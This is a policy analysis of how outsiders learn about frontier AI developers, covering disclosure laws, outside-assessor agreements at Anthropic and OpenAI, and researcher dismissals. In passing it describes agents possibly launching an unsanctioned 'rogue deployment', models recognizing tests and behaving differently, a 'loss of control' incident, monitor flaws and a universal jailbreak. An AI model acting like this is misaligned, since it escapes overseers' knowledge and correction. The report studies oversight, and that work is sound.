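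The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares scores on public and private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But open models have improved since May. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's models profitable.

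Epoch AI compared open models with closed models that were already on the market. If those closed models are three to six months behind developers' internal models, as Nardo expected, someone who uses only open models is seven to ten months behind a developer's staff.

### How much does a better model help with this research?

No one appears to have published a measurement of how much AI assistance improves policy, strategy or conceptual research, or of how much more the newest model helps than the one before it. The closest evidence comes from programmers and from surveys in which people judge their own work. The Forethought researcher's complaint shows that at least one strategist found Fable worth using, but not how much the blocks hindered their work.

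Public models may well be good enough for a lot of this work. SaferAI simulated its panels of experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which anyone could buy. The main doubts about the results concerned the benchmarks and the simulated experts' judgement, and a newer model could have improved only the judgement. Halstead and Righetti's worm model was missing a test result, which a better AI research assistant could not have supplied. Taking twice as long to write their account of past worms would not have made it less accurate.

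Speed matters more when outsiders have to keep up with a developer. If a company's staff use AI to write a 1,000-page safety case in a week, and outside reviewers have three weeks to check it before release, reviewers with a weak AI assistant could miss errors they would have found with more time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give four outside assessors deep access to its internal models and systems. That access depends on what each evaluation needs, and doesn't obviously let the assessors use the models for their other research.

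An experiment could randomly assign strategists either the newest public model or one from six months earlier, and have reviewers grade their reports without knowing which model each strategist used. Grading would be hard, because a newer model might make a bad argument more persuasive, and it can take years to find out whether strategic advice was good. Forecasting would be easier to test, since forecasters using the two models could answer the same questions and get scores within a few months.

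## Can disclosure or outside assessors supply the missing facts?

Even with a better AI assistant, an outsider can't learn how much compute a company used or how often its agents misbehaved last month unless someone who knows releases those facts. Lawmakers can make companies disclose them, and companies can let in outside assessors who report what they find. So far, both methods have given the public more conclusions than evidence.

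### What the laws require

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how recent rules treat AI systems that a company uses only internally. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, have nearly identical provisions on such systems. The EU's Code of Practice explains how companies that sign it can meet their duties under the AI Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
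| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Public | Public | Goes to the EU's AI Office |
| Report on a new model | Public, before release | Public, before release | Detailed report to the AI Office when the model goes on the market |
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary every quarter to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Confidential summary every quarter to an office in the Department of Financial Services | The framework covers them in general terms |
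| Serious incidents | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | To the same New York office within 72 hours | To the AI Office, at any stage of the model's life |

Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's law also lets members of the public report incidents, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The EU Code asks companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

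The public therefore gets policies and reports on released models, while the little that the laws require companies to disclose about internal use goes to regulators. Regulators get summaries instead of test results, and Kwon and Casper found nothing in either state law that would let regulators check whether a summary is accurate. Both laws also require a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines "extensively".

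Companies also decide which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day through February. By March the system may be able to do much more, but if the company considers each change minor, it doesn't have to report any of them until the next quarterly summary.

Outside researchers may gain most from the incident reports. According to its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the California Office of Emergency Services must report to the Legislature every year, starting on 1 January 2027, on the incidents it has reviewed. But none of the provisions that Kwon and Casper describe requires a company to publish its training compute or how much AI has sped up its research.

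### Knowing what to ask for

Kwon and Casper also argue that oversight of internal AI systems is circular. A regulator normally determines whether an activity falls under its rules and then demands documents. When a model never leaves the company, the regulator needs to know the model's training compute, capabilities and uses to determine whether the rules apply. But it can't demand that information until it has established that they do.

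The clearest case is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress. It would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights from any developer the bill covers, but the department would first have to know which developers those are. A company could break the rule undetected for years by using a model only internally, unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model. New York solves part of this problem by making large developers register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The state will then know who the developers are, but not which models they use internally.

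The argument is less convincing about companies than about models. Regulators already know that OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models, and can write to both companies. They may not know that a particular unreleased model exists, or that agents have set up a message board.

A government can ask much better questions once something has gone visibly wrong. In September 2026, after the July attack on Hugging Face became public, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state sued the company on 16 November, and that the state says the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions. According to ITPro, the attorney general has called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". An outsider can use that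 count, but it is one side's claim in a lawsuit.

### METR's pilot with four companies

Companies can also volunteer information. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also told METR what these models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then decided which of its unpublished facts METR could disclose in the public report. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

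METR assessed each company's use of AI over one month instead of testing a single model before its release, so it could examine risks from models that no customer had used. It concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made it very hard to stop.

METR says the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could leave without the public finding out, as long as it hadn't yet approved the use of its unpublished information. Such withdrawals could make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose eight companies join a similar assessment and four have serious problems. If two of those four leave, the report covers six companies, and the share with serious problems falls from half to a third. Readers can't correct for this because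 they don't know that anyone left.

The companies could also redact or anonymize unpublished facts about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR reported that no company had redacted anything important to those conclusions, apart from cases noted in the text. This helps readers, but they have to rely on METR's judgement of what was important.

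METR also admits that its need for good working relationships affected the report. That need is one reason METR offered the silent exit, and it made METR slower to object to redactions. In some cases METR left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but a researcher can't learn from a report written this way which company monitors its agents worst.

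### Why Apollo Research wants to see the training

Most outside evaluators have tested models that were nearly ready for release. Apollo Research (2026), which studies whether AI systems deceive the people in charge of them, argues that this testing can lose its value as models learn to recognize tests. A model that can deceive people and recognize a test could behave well during the test and differently afterwards. In that case, testing the finished model would come too late, and evaluators would need to examine how the company trained it and whether the training rewarded deception.

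Developers understand their own training runs far better than an outsider could, as Apollo Research acknowledges. But noticing how a model comes to scheme against its developers probably takes different skills from building a model, and a company gains no advantage over its competitors by being good at noticing this. A specialist group could develop those skills and use them at several companies if outside assessments of training became normal. The group could also examine secret records and publish only its conclusion.

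In its review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR suspected that the model had behaved better because it recognized artificial tests, which supports Apollo's concern. Training records don't have this problem, because reading a log doesn't change what it contains. But they can be incomplete or too long to read, and an assessor may not know which rewards lead to deception.

### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

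NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, covers the three tiers of outside assessors that Anthropic described in October 2026. First-tier assessors investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Second-tier assessors get more information and can publish without approval. The third tier adds access similar to an employee's, and so far only METR has it.

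Anthropic's staff can talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, with a few exceptions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). One exception is the architecture of Anthropic's models, because Anthropic fears leaks from assessors who may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic says it will generally try to share architecture details when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it prevents most of METR from checking the team's reasoning.

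OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms. Each assessor has its own task:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against OpenAI, and check whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, setting its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment, of its monitoring.
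- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models late in training.
- Goodfire will study the models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish some of what it learns.

Apollo's agreement is the one with the most published detail, so it is the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
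| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about whether models subvert oversight |
| Team and time | Six people; the first assessment took eleven weeks | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Staff can share information as with a colleague | OpenAI selects the staff |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
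| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance; METR can dispute a redaction publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |

Apollo's team will probably put in more hours than METR's did in its first assessment at Anthropic, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees for eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. Six people working full-time for four months would come to about 100. Both periods are long by past standards. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists earlier tests that lasted from less than a week to two weeks.

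The limits on using what staff say could matter a lot. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but readers won't learn what the engineer said.

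These terms are still better than those of a test that METR and Redwood Research carried out on OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, another Reuters report, says the public got a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the assessors couldn't disclose on their own that it had done so. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the assessors hadn't verified this.

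In September Sam Altman promised assessors "employee-like access", but critics say the November agreements fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR's role is also narrower than METR proposed in October, which OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote.

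On paper, then, Anthropic's terms are better for outsiders who want to learn something unexpected, because METR can follow up on what employees tell it. In practice, though, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public from the assessment METR published in November, which is hard to reconcile with "narrow" categories.

### Small teams that depend on goodwill

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects a team with employee-level access to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents and to leave some things unreviewed. Krell sells security services, so he may favour bigger audits, but the investigation of the Hugging Face incident supports him. Three people had six days at OpenAI's offices. To read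 all 70,000 messages and files between them, each would have had to read about eight a minute for eight hours a day. They gave much of the reading to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, described the agents' output as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

More assessors would help with the volume of documents, but they would still need the company's invitation. Anthropic compares its scheme to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank can't remove its examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their assessors. NDTV reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open during the talks.

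Governments also depend on developers' goodwill for some of their testing. Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). Access doesn't guarantee influence either. In April, the institute's specialists took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that OpenAI had no obligation to listen to the institute.

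An assessor that annoys a company may not be invited back, and without access it can learn very little. Anthropic says assessors should own no stake in the company and not depend on it for money or operations. This removes one kind of pressure, but assessors would still need the company to let them in. A law that gave assessors a right of entry, or let a regulator choose them, would address that dependence more directly.

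### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (AFP, *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, The Standard). OpenAI didn't name the employees or METR in the statement. The Wall Street Journal identified the employees as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, the accusations included passing material to an outside AI safety organization, but the reports didn't identify the organization or the material.

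Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but that it said this only verbally and gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he added. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The researchers wrote in their joint letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

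OpenAI disputes their account. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what the researchers shared.

The dismissals could make assessments less informative even if OpenAI was justified. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure which conversations with an assessor are safe, and may say as little as possible. The researchers wrote that they feared their former colleagues would react this way. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing a rule for what employees may tell assessors, without discussing the three cases.

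### Conclusions without the evidence

Apollo's idea of an assessor who reads secret records and reports only a conclusion works best for yes-or-no questions. Even then, the answer's value depends on how likely the assessor was to notice a problem. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has a serious hidden problem, and the assessor finds none. The chance falls to about 2% if the assessor would have noticed such a problem 80% of the time, but only to about 8% if the assessor would have noticed it 20% of the time. Readers can estimate that detection rate partly from the assessor's methods, access and time, which a company can usually let the assessor describe without revealing its secrets. Apollo plans to publish its methods, along with the questions it couldn't assess.

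METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace also helps researchers who need a number to choose between plans, but it doesn't help with the dispute about compute bottlenecks.

Outsiders also lose the chance to find what the assessor missed. Fithian could reanalyse METR's time horizons because METR had published the data, but outsiders cannot do the same with the redacted evidence on Anthropic. For its first review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) was unable to publish the company's answers to the checklist, so readers could not examine them.

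Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that assessors also need secrecy, to protect the test questions they hold back. A developer that saw the questions could train its model on them, and the model's next score would mean little.

### Figures worth publishing

Outside researchers could do a lot with a few numbers. The five in this table would help most with thresholds, forecasts, risk estimates and comparisons of plans:

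| Figure | Main use | Reason to keep it private | A less revealing version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each model's training compute, with reinforcement learning listed separately | Thresholds and forecasts | Shows rivals how the company trains | Ranges, a few months after release |
| Share of compute that goes to experiments, and how much of it is fully booked | The dispute about bottlenecks | Shows rivals where research is slow | A rounded percentage once a year |
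| Speed of progress compared with a fixed earlier period | Choosing between plans | May encourage rivals to go faster | An estimate and a range, without the causes |
| How far the best internal model is ahead of the best public one | Short-term forecasts | Reveals unreleased products | The gap in months |
| Serious incidents and blocked attempts at misuse | Threat models and risk estimates | Details may expose weaknesses that still exist | Counts by type |

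Anthropic's general position is that some of its safety information would help malicious people, and that facts about compute and training are commercially sensitive. As with the redactions in METR's assessment, this is a weaker reason to withhold rounded numbers. If a company said a model took between 2 and 4 × 10^25 operations to train, everyone would know it was above the EU's threshold and below 10^26, but a rival would learn little about how to build a similar model.

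Incident counts are the easiest of these figures to misread. A company that monitors its agents carefully will find more incidents than one that hardly looks, so ranking companies by count would make the careful one look worse. If each company also reported how many hours of agent work it had monitored, outsiders could calculate a rate. For example, a company with 10 incidents in 100,000 monitored hours has more than three times the rate of a company with 30 incidents in a million.

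Assessors could make rounded figures more credible. A company would publish a range for its training compute or speed of progress, and an assessor with access to the full records would say whether the true value falls inside it. METR did something close to this when it compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. If Anthropic had published a range in August, outsiders could have used it more than two months before METR's assessment came out.
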